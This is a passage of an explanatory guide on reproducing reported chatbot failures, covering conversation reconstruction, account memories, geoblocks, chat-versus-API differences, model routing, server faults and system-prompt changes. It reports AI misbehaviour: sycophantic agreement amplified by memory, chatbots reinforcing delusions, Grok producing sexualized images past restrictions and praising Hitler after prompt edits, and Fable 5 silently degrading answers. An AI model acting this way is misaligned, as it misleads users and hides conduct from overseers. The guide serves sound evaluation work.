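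The doctors did not have the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. They worked out from the timing that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, then asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The answer included bromide and noted that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Their article does not give the exact wording of their question or the number of attempts.

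This makes the man's account more credible, because it shows that one of the two possible versions would name bromide in reply to a short question. But the doctors' question, as they describe it, did not mention food. They think the substitution probably made sense for other purposes, such as cleaning. If the man's question was equally general, ChatGPT may have given a chemical answer that he then applied to his diet, but the same answer was a far worse failure if he said that he wanted to season his meals.

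The doctors acknowledge that nobody will ever know for certain what he read. Live Science's headline, *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, suggests more than the evidence supports. He consulted ChatGPT while planning a diet, but without the log no one can tell whether he mentioned the diet. Asking both versions the question many times, with and without a mention of food, would have shown how often each recommended eating bromide, but it would not have recovered his conversation.

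### How to reconstruct missing context

If the reporter still has the conversation, a tester can replay it instead of guessing. Huang and colleagues did this with 229 real conversations, giving each model everything up to a user's message and having it write the next reply. Anyone who opens a shared ChatGPT conversation can also continue it in their own account, although that account may have different settings.

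Without a transcript, a tester can work backwards. Tack and colleagues started from a known final request and used a language model to invent earlier turns that could plausibly have led to it. A tester can do the same with the question in a screenshot:

1. Send the bare prompt many times, each time in a new conversation, and count the failures.
2. Before trying anything else, list the additions to test, using clues in the screenshot. An answer that refers to "the drops" suggests that an earlier message named them.
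3. Add one item, such as an earlier turn, a file or a custom instruction, and keep everything else the same.
4. Send earlier turns as separate messages and let the model reply to each.
5. If no single addition brings the failure back, try combinations.
6. Repeat both the bare prompt and the successful addition with fresh attempts. Report every addition tested, including those that made no difference.

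*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) used a similar design to test AI agents on scientific tasks. It introduced one change at one turn, kept the system prompt, tools and model settings fixed, and ran each condition three times. Three runs can be enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but they are too few to catch one rare error, as with the three readers.

For the fever medicine, suppose a tester makes 40 attempts under each of five conditions, with these invented results:

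| What the model receives | Tenfold overdoses in 40 attempts |
|---|---|
| The bare question | 0 |
| An earlier turn giving the child's weight, then the question | 0 |
| An earlier turn naming ordinary syrup, then the question | 0 |
| Turns naming ordinary syrup and then correcting this to drops ten times as strong, then the question | 9 |
| The syrup, the correction and the question in one message | 1 |

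The correction is the likely trigger. The model seems to go on calculating for syrup after the parent has switched to drops, so it gives a volume that would be reasonable for syrup but not for drops. This would be a serious fault, since parents do correct themselves, and the three readers could not have found it with the question alone. The tester should still ask whether the parent made such a correction, because the experiment shows only that this history can produce the overdose.

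### The risk of manufacturing a failure

A tester with enough freedom to invent earlier turns can make a model fail in ways the reporter never saw. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used software to search for conversations that would produce chosen behaviours. With a few thousand queries per task, the searches succeeded in 45%, 19% and 77% of cases on three tasks, while fixed conversations from existing tests found few failures or none. Such searches are a good way to find weaknesses before users do, but the failures they find are poor evidence of what happened to a particular user.

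Chance can also make a harmless addition look like the cause. Suppose the bare prompt fails 5% of the time and the tester tries 20 different additions once each. Even if none has any effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one attempt will fail. More attempts with the same addition guard against this error, because a prompt with a harmless addition will seldom fail at a higher rate than the bare prompt.

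What the tester adds also matters. If the added turn has a parent mention the product or correct a detail, the model should still give a safe dose, so a failure supports the complaint. If the turn states the tenfold dose as a doctor's advice, the model may only be repeating what the tester told it. If the overdose appears only after an instruction to play a careless doctor, the tester has found a way to stage the screenshot but has no evidence that an ordinary parent would get the same answer.

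## Does the answer depend on the user's account and country?

A tester can reconstruct the whole conversation and still give the model different input, because the product may add text from the user's account. Suppose the parent's chatbot stored a note months ago that the family uses infant drops. The three readers' accounts would not contain that note. Providers also offer different features, filters or models to users in different countries and on different payment plans.

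### What an account adds to the context

Memories reach the model as ordinary text. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, prints the system prompt it used. The prompt has spaces for the user's survey answers and a summary of past conversations, and it instructs the model to tailor its responses if either space is filled.

Commercial chatbots can draw on saved memories, old chats, custom instructions, and the user's name and location. Gemini can also use a person's Google search history. Many users do not know this. In a spring 2025 survey reported in *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, 68% of ChatGPT users did not know that the chatbot kept a list of memories about them. Among those whose list already had entries, 55% did not know. Someone who reports a failure may therefore sincerely believe that they only asked the question, when the chatbot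 also used stored information about them.

Asking the chatbot is a poor way to check what information it has about a user. The same survey had users ask ChatGPT for their name. When they had entered it in their custom instructions, ChatGPT still answered 39% of the time that it did not know. It also gave a name for 36 people who had not entered one, and 15 of those names were wrong. A reporter should copy the memories and instructions directly from the settings pages.

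Payment tier and age settings can change the system as well as the text. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for logged-in adults in the United States on its Free and Go tiers, according to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*. If one of those users reported an offensive advertisement beside a medical answer, a tester in Germany or on a more expensive tier could not reproduce it. Providers also run A/B tests, which give some users a different version to compare results. Users usually cannot tell which version they have.

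### Identical prompts from 800 real users

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) measured how much answers vary among real accounts. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who pasted 13 prompts into their own chatbots and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API. Those requests were *stateless*: the model received no history or information about a user.

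On the nine prompts that asked for recommendations, real users' answers were more varied than the stateless ones. When the prompt asked for five companies the user might like, 93% of the stateless answers included Tesla and 91% included Patagonia, compared with 35% and 37% among real users. Real users' answers also varied on questions with a correct answer. On one four-option medical question, every option appeared in at least one real user's answer. However, the researchers had deliberately picked questions on which the stateless answers already varied.

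It is unclear how much of this variety came from personalization. The real users went through a chat product and the stateless requests did not, and that difference alone can change answers. Half of the people who started the survey did not finish it. The researchers told participants to start a new chat for each question, but in a sample of shared links, 4 of the 32 usable ones contained earlier turns.

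The researchers simulated users through the API to isolate the effect of personal information. They gave the model either a stranger's chat history or a short invented profile, then asked 514 multiple-choice questions. For 23% of the questions, at least one of ten simulated users with a history got an answer from GPT-4o mini that had not appeared in ten stateless attempts. The figure was 13% for users with profiles. Some of these new answers are due to chance, because ten more stateless attempts would also have produced a few.

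Simulated users can exaggerate personalization as well. When Wang, Beeghly and colleagues added the sentence "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* every time, compared with 6% of the time when the sentence said "White". But of the study's 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black, only one got that recommendation. Real accounts did show some differences, such as haircut suggestions that varied by gender. A tester who types a reporter's traits into the prompt makes those traits part of the question, and may get a far stronger effect than the reporter's account would produce.

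Accounts with nothing stored in them seem to get much the same answers. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent standard test questions through eleven new accounts for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with memory and other personalization turned off. They found no significant differences due to the account. A sample of eleven accounts probably wouldn't detect an A/B test affecting one user in a thousand, but the result suggests that an account's contents usually matter more than which account is used.

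### Memory can make a chatbot more agreeable

Many reported failures involve a chatbot that endorsed a bad plan or a false belief. These reports are especially hard to check from another account, because information about a user can make a model more likely to agree with that user.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile summarizing those conversations. The researchers counted an answer as too agreeable if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

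| Model | Too agreeable with no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues think this may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. If so, a tester who pastes a reporter's memories into a new chat may not reproduce the failure, because the provider's instruction for using them is missing.

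Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested whether the profile has to fit the user in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They wrote 3,298 messages, each inviting agreement from a specific invented person, and sent them to 14 models. Placing that person's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Another person's profile made little difference. The effect shrank to between 2 and 4 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

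The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so how much a missing memory matters depends heavily on the model. Because the people were synthetic and the messages were designed to elicit agreement, the figures do not measure how often real users get such answers. They do illustrate why a tester's own account is a bad substitute for the reporter's, since its memories describe a different person.

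### Blocks that apply only in some places

Providers often launch a feature in one country first, or filter answers where a law requires it. Longpre and colleagues note that developers want a flaw report to give the user's location because of such laws. A tester abroad should send the prompt in its original language, so that only the location differs.

A failure can disappear for some users and continue for others, as happened with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In early January 2026, Grok drew widespread condemnation for producing images of undressed women and children. On 9 January, xAI restricted image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app still offered image generation for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

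On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also announced a *geoblock*, which would prevent users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. The statement, as DW quotes it, applied the geoblock to "the Grok account" and "Grok in X" and did not mention the separate app or website.

The next day the Associated Press found that free users could still reach the editing tool through an "Edit image" button on X and on Grok's own website and app. Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* that a free account in California could still generate pictures of people in bikinis. In Britain, where the geoblock applied, some requests produced a refusal message. But TechSpot cites tests by The Verge in which free accounts there could still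 undress images of real women through X's apps and websites.

For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and gave Grok a series of prompts after the restrictions. Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*. Grok's public account on X was producing fewer sexualized images by then, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, but the chatbot still made them even when reporters warned that the subjects would be humiliated.

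Someone who asked the public Grok account for such an edit and was refused could have concluded in good faith that xAI had fixed the fault, but tests through other routes show that it had not. Those tests are weaker evidence about the effect of country alone, because the journalists used different photographs and prompts and the company was changing its restrictions during the same weeks. Measuring the effect of the geoblock would have required sending the same request through the same route at the same time from one country where the block applied and one where it did not.

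### How paired accounts separate noise from personalization

Search engine researchers have a design for this type of comparison. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) extended their 2013 method. To test whether Google personalized results by gender, they created four accounts: one male, one "other" and two identical female ones. A program searched for the same 120 terms from all four accounts at the same moments, every day for 30 days.

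Any difference between the two identical accounts' results had to be noise, for example from an A/B test. The researchers would attribute a difference to gender only if results for accounts of different genders differed more than those for the identical pair. They sent all searches from the same small block of internet addresses to the same Google data centre. They also waited 11 minutes between searches, because an earlier search could influence the next one. For example, someone who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop "urban outfitters" got results about the shop's Hawaiian branches.

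"Measuring Personalization of Web Search" compared the Google and Bing results of 300 real users with those of fresh accounts. It attributed differences in 11.7% of Google's results and 15.8% of Bing's to personalization. Of the traits it tested, only being logged in and the IP address had a measurable effect. The figures describe the search engines of 2012 and 2013, but comparing real users with fresh accounts still works as a method.

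Chatbots need one change to the design. Two identical accounts will nearly always get differently worded answers because of sampling, so comparing the wording would show close to 100% noise and hide any effect of personalization. Testers should compare failure rates instead, which takes many attempts from each account. Suppose three accounts ask about the fever medicine 100 times each, at the same times and always in a new chat, with these invented results:

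| Account | What it has stored | Tenfold overdoses in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 4 |
| B | Nothing | 6 |
| C | A note that the family uses infant drops | 19 |

Accounts A and B differ by 2 points, which is noise. Their average is 5%, so the note appears to add 14 points. If the note had no effect, a gap this large would appear by chance in fewer than one experiment in a thousand. A tester who asked A and C only once each would get the correct dose from both 77% of the time, and so would probably see no difference.

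The note might still not be the cause, because the provider could have put account C in a different A/B test. The tester can check by moving the note from C to A. If A then fails about 19% of the time and C about 5%, the note is responsible. If C keeps failing at the higher rate, the cause is something else about that account.

The same design works for countries, but using a VPN to appear to be in another country may not be enough. Hannák and colleagues routed their volunteers' searches through one internet address, and Google still returned shops near the volunteers' real locations. A tester who lives in the reporter's country is a better match.

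### What a clean account removes

A new account with memory turned off is good for measuring how a product responds to a new user. It keeps the tester's history out of the answer, and other people can set up a similar account to repeat the test. Wang, Baumann and colleagues went further and opened a browser with no stored data for each trial, but they could not rule out hidden routing or A/B tests.

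If a stored memory caused the failure, however, a clean account will never reproduce it. The parent's note about infant drops would be missing, so even a hundred correct answers would be no evidence about the parent's own account. A *temporary chat*, which some products offer for starting a conversation without memory, has the same drawback, though it keeps more of the reporter's conditions than a new account would.

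| Condition | Reporter's normal chat | Temporary chat in the same account | Tester's new account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories and past chats | Present, unless changed since the report | Normally absent | Absent |
| Custom instructions | Present, unless changed since the report | Depends on the product | Absent |
| Payment tier and age setting | Same | Same | May differ |
| Country | Same, unless the reporter has travelled | Same, unless the reporter has travelled | May differ |
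| A/B test group | Probably the same | Probably the same | May differ |

The reporter should repeat the prompt many times in normal chats, in temporary chats and in a new account. If the failure returns in normal chats but not in temporary ones, the likely cause is a memory, a past chat or a custom instruction. If it returns in both but not in the new account, possible causes include the tier, the age setting, the country and A/B tests. A similar failure rate in all three suggests that the account has little to do with it.

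Repeated attempts in the reporter's account can contaminate one another. A Google search influenced later ones for about ten minutes, but a chatbot that refers to past chats could use the first test conversation in every later one. The reporter should save a copy of the memories before starting, check after each attempt whether the product has added any, and delete the test chats as they go.

Few reporters will want to hand over an account. The memories that users volunteered to Wang, Beeghly and colleagues included detailed health histories, illegal drug use and facts about friends and children. Reporters can instead run the attempts themselves and share only the counts. They can also delete half of the memories, see whether the failure continues, and keep halving the set until they find the entry that matters. In the parent's case, that entry might be a harmless line about infant drops.

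## Do the chat product and the API reach the same system?

A tester who has restored the reporter's conversation and account settings may still be testing a different system. The parent typed the question about fever medicine into a chat window, but a researcher who wants to ask it 500 times will probably use a program to send it through the API.

Researchers have good reasons to prefer the API. It is easy to automate, it leaves out the tester's saved memories and old chats, and developers can write the system prompt and often set the temperature. Chat products suit people who type one question at a time. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy every message into ChatGPT by hand. Wang, Baumann and colleagues used software to control a browser, but they kept to 150 queries in three hours to respect the providers' limits, a pace at which 500 attempts take more than nine hours. They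 also warn that a provider's terms of service may restrict such automation.

### What differs between the two routes

| Part of the system | Chat product | API |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider writes it and usually hides it | Empty unless the developer writes one |
| Tools, such as web search | The product may use them automatically | Off unless the developer turns them on |
| Temperature and reasoning effort | The provider chooses them | The developer can often set them |
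| Filters | The provider may screen requests and answers | They may be weaker, stricter or absent |
| Model | One product name may cover several models | Usually the model the developer names |

An API test can therefore leave out the part that caused the failure. If the parent's chatbot searched the web and copied the excessive dose from an inaccurate page, a model without web search would not receive that page. The API may also return a dangerous answer that a filter in the chat product would have blocked.

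OpenAI offers some API model names for testing ChatGPT's behaviour. Its documentation described "gpt-5-chat-latest" as pointing to the GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was then using, while most business customers used other names. A tester who chooses the right name gets, at best, the same model that ChatGPT uses.

### Fifty-six conversations with ChatGPT

Kirgis and colleagues checked whether the models behind these special names reproduce what ChatGPT users see. They started with 14 opening messages from people drifting into delusions, conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. In one, a user who has slept for two hours believes that lifts stop at whichever floor the user thinks of, and asks for a plan to use this state. Another model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user for the rest of each conversation.

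Each opening message was used to start four 20-turn conversations, one each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in the chat product and through the API, for a total of 56. For the chat product, the researchers opened new paid accounts and used temporary chats, so stored memories could not affect the answers.

Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (disagreeing, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They rated each instance from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several. The table shows the average total per reply.

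| Behaviour | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, chat | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

Through the API, ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse than in the chat product, and ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better. Someone who tested only the API would have overestimated the improvement chat users saw, because the harmful score fell by 85% in the API and 69% in the chat product.

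With only 14 conversations in each condition, some of these differences could be due to chance. The gap in ChatGPT-4o's harmful score is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The same gap for ChatGPT-5 could easily be due to chance. Its gap in helpful behaviour is larger but still uncertain, so the evidence that ChatGPT-5 does better through the API is weak. The two assistants who graded the replies agreed only moderately on individual replies, but the main results were the same using either assistant's grades or a GPT-5 model's.

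The cause of the ChatGPT-4o gap is unclear. The researchers sent their API requests through OpenRouter, which may have contributed. Akimitsu found that this gateway accepted temperature settings for a model that does not support them. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that this happens through the API. Some of the better "ChatGPT-4o" replies in the chat product may therefore have come from another model. That does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the gap should then have grown as the conversations became more disturbing, but it was widest at the start and had closed by the last few turns.

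### Why did the same API name reverse its behaviour?

The study also compared its API conversations from early October 2025 with the original mid-August run of Spiral-Bench, the test that supplied the opening messages. Sam Paech, a co-author of the study, created Spiral-Bench. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times. ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, and in October that ratio was roughly reversed.

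A GPT-5 model assigned these scores. The human graders also found more helpful than harmful behaviour in the October conversations, but by a ratio of only 2.6 to 1, so the direction of the change is better supported than its size.

The August run belonged to a separate project, so a difference in procedure could have caused some of the change. But a different simulated user, gateway or grader would probably have changed both models' scores, and ChatGPT-4o's stayed stable while ChatGPT-5's changed. It is more likely that the model behind the name changed, since "gpt-5-chat-latest" is an alias that OpenAI designed to follow ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues describe the version as unchanged, but only the name is certain to have stayed the same.

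A person who reported that ChatGPT-5 encouraged a delusion in August could have been telling the truth, even if a careful tester used a model of the same name through the API in October and got sensible replies.

### Do benchmark scores carry over to chatbots?

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues measured the gap on a larger scale. They put questions from nine standard tests to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, five times through the chat product and five times through the API. To keep model updates from affecting the comparison, they submitted each question through both routes within seconds of each other.

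All seven systems were more accurate through the API than through the chat product, by 3.4 percentage points on average. Repeated answers to the same question also matched in correctness more often through the API, 96.9% of the time compared with 94.8%. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the accuracy gap between the API and the chat product was about as large as the gap between it and GPT-5.3 Instant when both ran through the API.

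Individual results differed far more. On a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in ChatGPT. On the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 outscored the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API, 92.4% to 87.3%, but scored slightly lower than Haiku in the chat product. Some scores were higher in the chat product. For example, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 93.9% on a test of social bias in ChatGPT and 91.5% through the API.

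The largest gap concerned sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Each pair of questions described the same personal conflict with the moral roles reversed, so a model that took the user's side both times was probably just agreeing. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the chat product. If a user reported that the chatbot had endorsed an unfair accusation, an API test would have made the report look less credible than it was. ChatGPT-4o was more sycophantic through the API, so testers cannot correct API results by assuming that the chat product is always more sycophantic or always less.

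Copying the chat product's settings into the API did not remove the difference. When the researchers added system prompts that had circulated publicly, the API answers became almost as inconsistent as the chat answers, but the average accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they count gaps in both directions as positive.) Changing the temperature or top-p had no significant effect on accuracy in any of eight experiments, and changing the reasoning effort had a significant effect in only one of eight.

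The study could not verify that both routes used the same snapshot, so some of the gap may come from different models. It also used standard test questions and paid accounts, including business accounts for ChatGPT, so the gap may differ in ordinary conversations or on free plans. The results are still a strong reason to test a reported chatbot failure in the chatbot itself. An API experiment can help find the cause once the tester has shown that the failure also occurs through the API.

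### Which model answered the question?

Routing can change which model answers, even within a single chat product. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched on 7 August 2025 (*Introducing GPT-5*, 2025), used a router to choose between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for hard ones. Fortune (2025) reported that many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* explains that the router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's stated wishes. A phrase such as "think hard about this" could send a request to the reasoning model. A tester who reworded the parent's question and added "please think carefully" might have changed the model as well as the prompt. OpenAI also kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, so the same question could go to a different model a month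 later.

When ChatGPT users reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" models took over. A parent who had used ChatGPT all afternoon might have received the overdose advice from a mini model, while three readers with unused allowances got the full-sized one. The API gave developers direct access to the reasoning model and its smaller versions. A researcher who used the API would have tested a model that did not write most of ChatGPT's answers.

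Users often suspect providers of lowering quality for everyone when the servers are busy, which is different from switching a user to a smaller model after a usage limit. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but outsiders cannot check this directly.

Some systems also switch models depending on the subject of the request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) announced that automated checks would send some requests for Fable 5 to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The checks looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy Fable's abilities into another model. Anthropic said it would inform users of every switch and that fewer than 5% of sessions involved one. It had deliberately made the checks cautious, so they sometimes caught harmless requests.

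Since then, Anthropic has changed where some flagged requests go. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 for biology and chemistry requests and Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking requests. The sensitive biology topics include toxicology, so a parent's question about an overdose could conceivably trigger the switch. The checks cover everything the model reads, including memories, files and search results, so the same question may go to Opus in the parent's account and to Fable in a reader's.

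After a switch, Opus answers the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back. The app labels a switched answer with the model that wrote it, but a reporter can easily crop out the label. In the API, a flagged request stops unless the developer has set up a fallback. A tester who sends the parent's prompt to Fable 5 through the API may therefore get no answer, even though the parent got a wrong one from Opus.

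At launch, when Fable 5 detected work on developing advanced language models, it gave worse answers without switching models or notifying the user, according to Silicon Canals. Anthropic apologized and said it would make this safeguard visible, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, which cites The Verge. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting the stronger model or a lesser one under the same name. Seeing no notice was therefore weak evidence about which system had answered.

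### When only some servers are faulty

Two people can use the same product and model at the same moment but reach different servers. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users meaningless strings of words. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced this to an update that made the software choose slightly wrong numbers when converting the model's output into tokens. The error occurred only in certain configurations of graphics processors. Less than eight hours after first posting about the problem, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT was working normally, so someone who tried a reported prompt the next afternoon would have found nothing wrong.

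Anthropic had a longer and more confusing episode in August and September 2025, when three separate faults affected Claude. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures for the first fault. From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem far worse. The table shows how likely a tester was to reach a wrong server at least once, calculated from Anthropic's figures.

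| Requests for Claude Sonnet 4 | Share sent to wrong servers | Chance of at least one in 3 requests | Chance of at least one in 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the fault began | 0.8% | 2.4% | 55% |
| Worst hour, 31 August | 16% | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Amazon's Bedrock service, at its peak | 0.18% | 0.5% | 16% |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI service | Under 0.0004% | Under 0.002% | Under 0.04% |

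Even in the worst hour, three readers who each sent one request would probably all have missed the fault, and so would someone who sent a hundred requests through Amazon. The chance of seeing a bad answer was even lower, because requests sent to the wrong server did not always get a bad reply.

The routing was also "sticky", which violates the calculation's assumption that each request had an independent chance of going to the wrong server. After one message went to a wrong server, later messages in the exchange probably went there too. One user might therefore get bad answers repeatedly while another got none, and a tester who repeated a prompt 100 times in the same conversation might effectively have tested one server. Stickiness also concentrated the complaints. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

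The second fault began on 25 August and occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. It did not affect Claude on other companies' services, so someone who checked a screenshot of such an answer through Amazon or Google could not have reproduced it.

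The third fault came from the software that translates a model's calculations into instructions for Google's processors. The fault sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration, which could change answers even at temperature 0. This depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5. As a precaution, it also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, where its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

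Anthropic's ordinary tests missed the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes it as saying that each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Users' reports seemed to contradict one another even though many were accurate.

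Early public notices can understate such a fault. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote in *Model output quality* (2025) that the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The figure of 16% for the worst hour came eight days later. A report may still be correct even if the provider fails to reproduce it. When Claude Code became forgetful in spring 2026, Anthropic found that two unrelated experiments had at first made the fault hard to reproduce internally.

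A tester who suspects a faulty server should start a new conversation for every attempt, spread the attempts over several hours and record the time of each. Clustered failures suggest a server fault or a change in routing, since failures from ordinary sampling should be scattered. The provider's status page may later explain a cluster, but it may never list a fault that affects few requests.

### The same model from different hosts

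Many models are available from several companies. Azure adds an extra content filter, and Abraham and Bucknall found that hosts also differ in numerical precision and retirement dates. Safety updates may also reach hosts at different times. Anthropic's 6 August 2026 change to its biology checks for Fable 5 reached its own products first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow.

Hosts also choose how precisely to store the numbers in a model. Storing them at lower precision, called *quantization*, saves memory and can make the model faster, but it changes the calculations slightly. This change affects every request, unlike the rounding differences caused by batching. Together AI discloses each model's precision, including a four-bit format for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Groq offers the same model without disclosing its precision. None of the other six hosts that Abraham and Bucknall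 examined disclosed theirs, so a tester usually cannot tell whether two hosts are running equivalent copies.

A model's retirement date can differ by months between hosts. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon listed it until 10 September. Cohere retired one version of its Command R model in September 2025, and Amazon kept it available for another eleven months. Someone investigating an old report should check other hosts before concluding that the model is gone. If the failure appears there, the retired model could produce it. If it does not, the host's filters, precision or default settings may be the reason.

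## Could a hidden instruction have changed?

A tester can match the reporter's product, account and country, reach the same model, and still get a different answer because the provider has rewritten the system prompt since the report. This is one of the easiest changes a provider can make, because the system prompt is ordinary text and editing it requires no retraining. An edit takes effect at once, and restoring the old text reverses it. The model's name and snapshot stay the same because the trained network has not changed.

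*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's published prompts for Claude. Within months, the instructions changed from permitting fiction with sexual or violent themes, within limits, to ruling out graphic sexual or violent writing. If one user complained about a violent story under the first wording and another tried to reproduce it under the second, Claude would have been following different rules each time.

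A failure caused by a hidden instruction stops when the provider removes the instruction. Suppose the parent's chatbot normally asks which fever medicine is in the cupboard. On Monday the provider adds a hidden instruction to give one figure and ask no questions, and on Tuesday it removes the instruction. If the parent asked on Monday and the three readers asked on Wednesday, a thousand correct answers on Wednesday would be little evidence that the chatbot answered the parent correctly.

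### A few hours in May 2025

Grok replies publicly on X when users mention its account. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt for these replies without authorization. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Users who asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, or what a baseball player earned, got replies about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa.

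On the same day, CNBC got similar replies from several accounts, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025). This was good evidence that the screenshots were real and that the cause was not one user's stored memories. By Thursday morning Grok's answer had changed. The episode lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Many of the original replies also disappeared from X, so someone who began checking on Thursday would have found Grok behaving normally, with little evidence of the earlier behavior except screenshots.

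xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier. As Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and a co-founder blamed an employee who had made an unapproved prompt change. After the May episode, xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its system prompts from then on. It did not disclose the wording of the unauthorized edit, so outsiders could not test whether that edit would produce the replies.

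### Sixteen hours in July 2025

The next episode is better documented, partly because xAI had begun publishing its prompts. The dates below come from PolitiFact, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, and the edits that Neumann and colleagues reproduce.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
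|---|---|
| Weekend of 4 July | xAI adds lines to the published prompt telling Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | An update to the software around Grok brings back a set of old instructions |
| 8 July | Grok praises Hitler and calls itself "MechaHitler". xAI starts investigating in the morning and stops the public replies after the update has been live for 16 hours |
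| 9 July | xAI deletes the line about politically incorrect claims from the published prompt |
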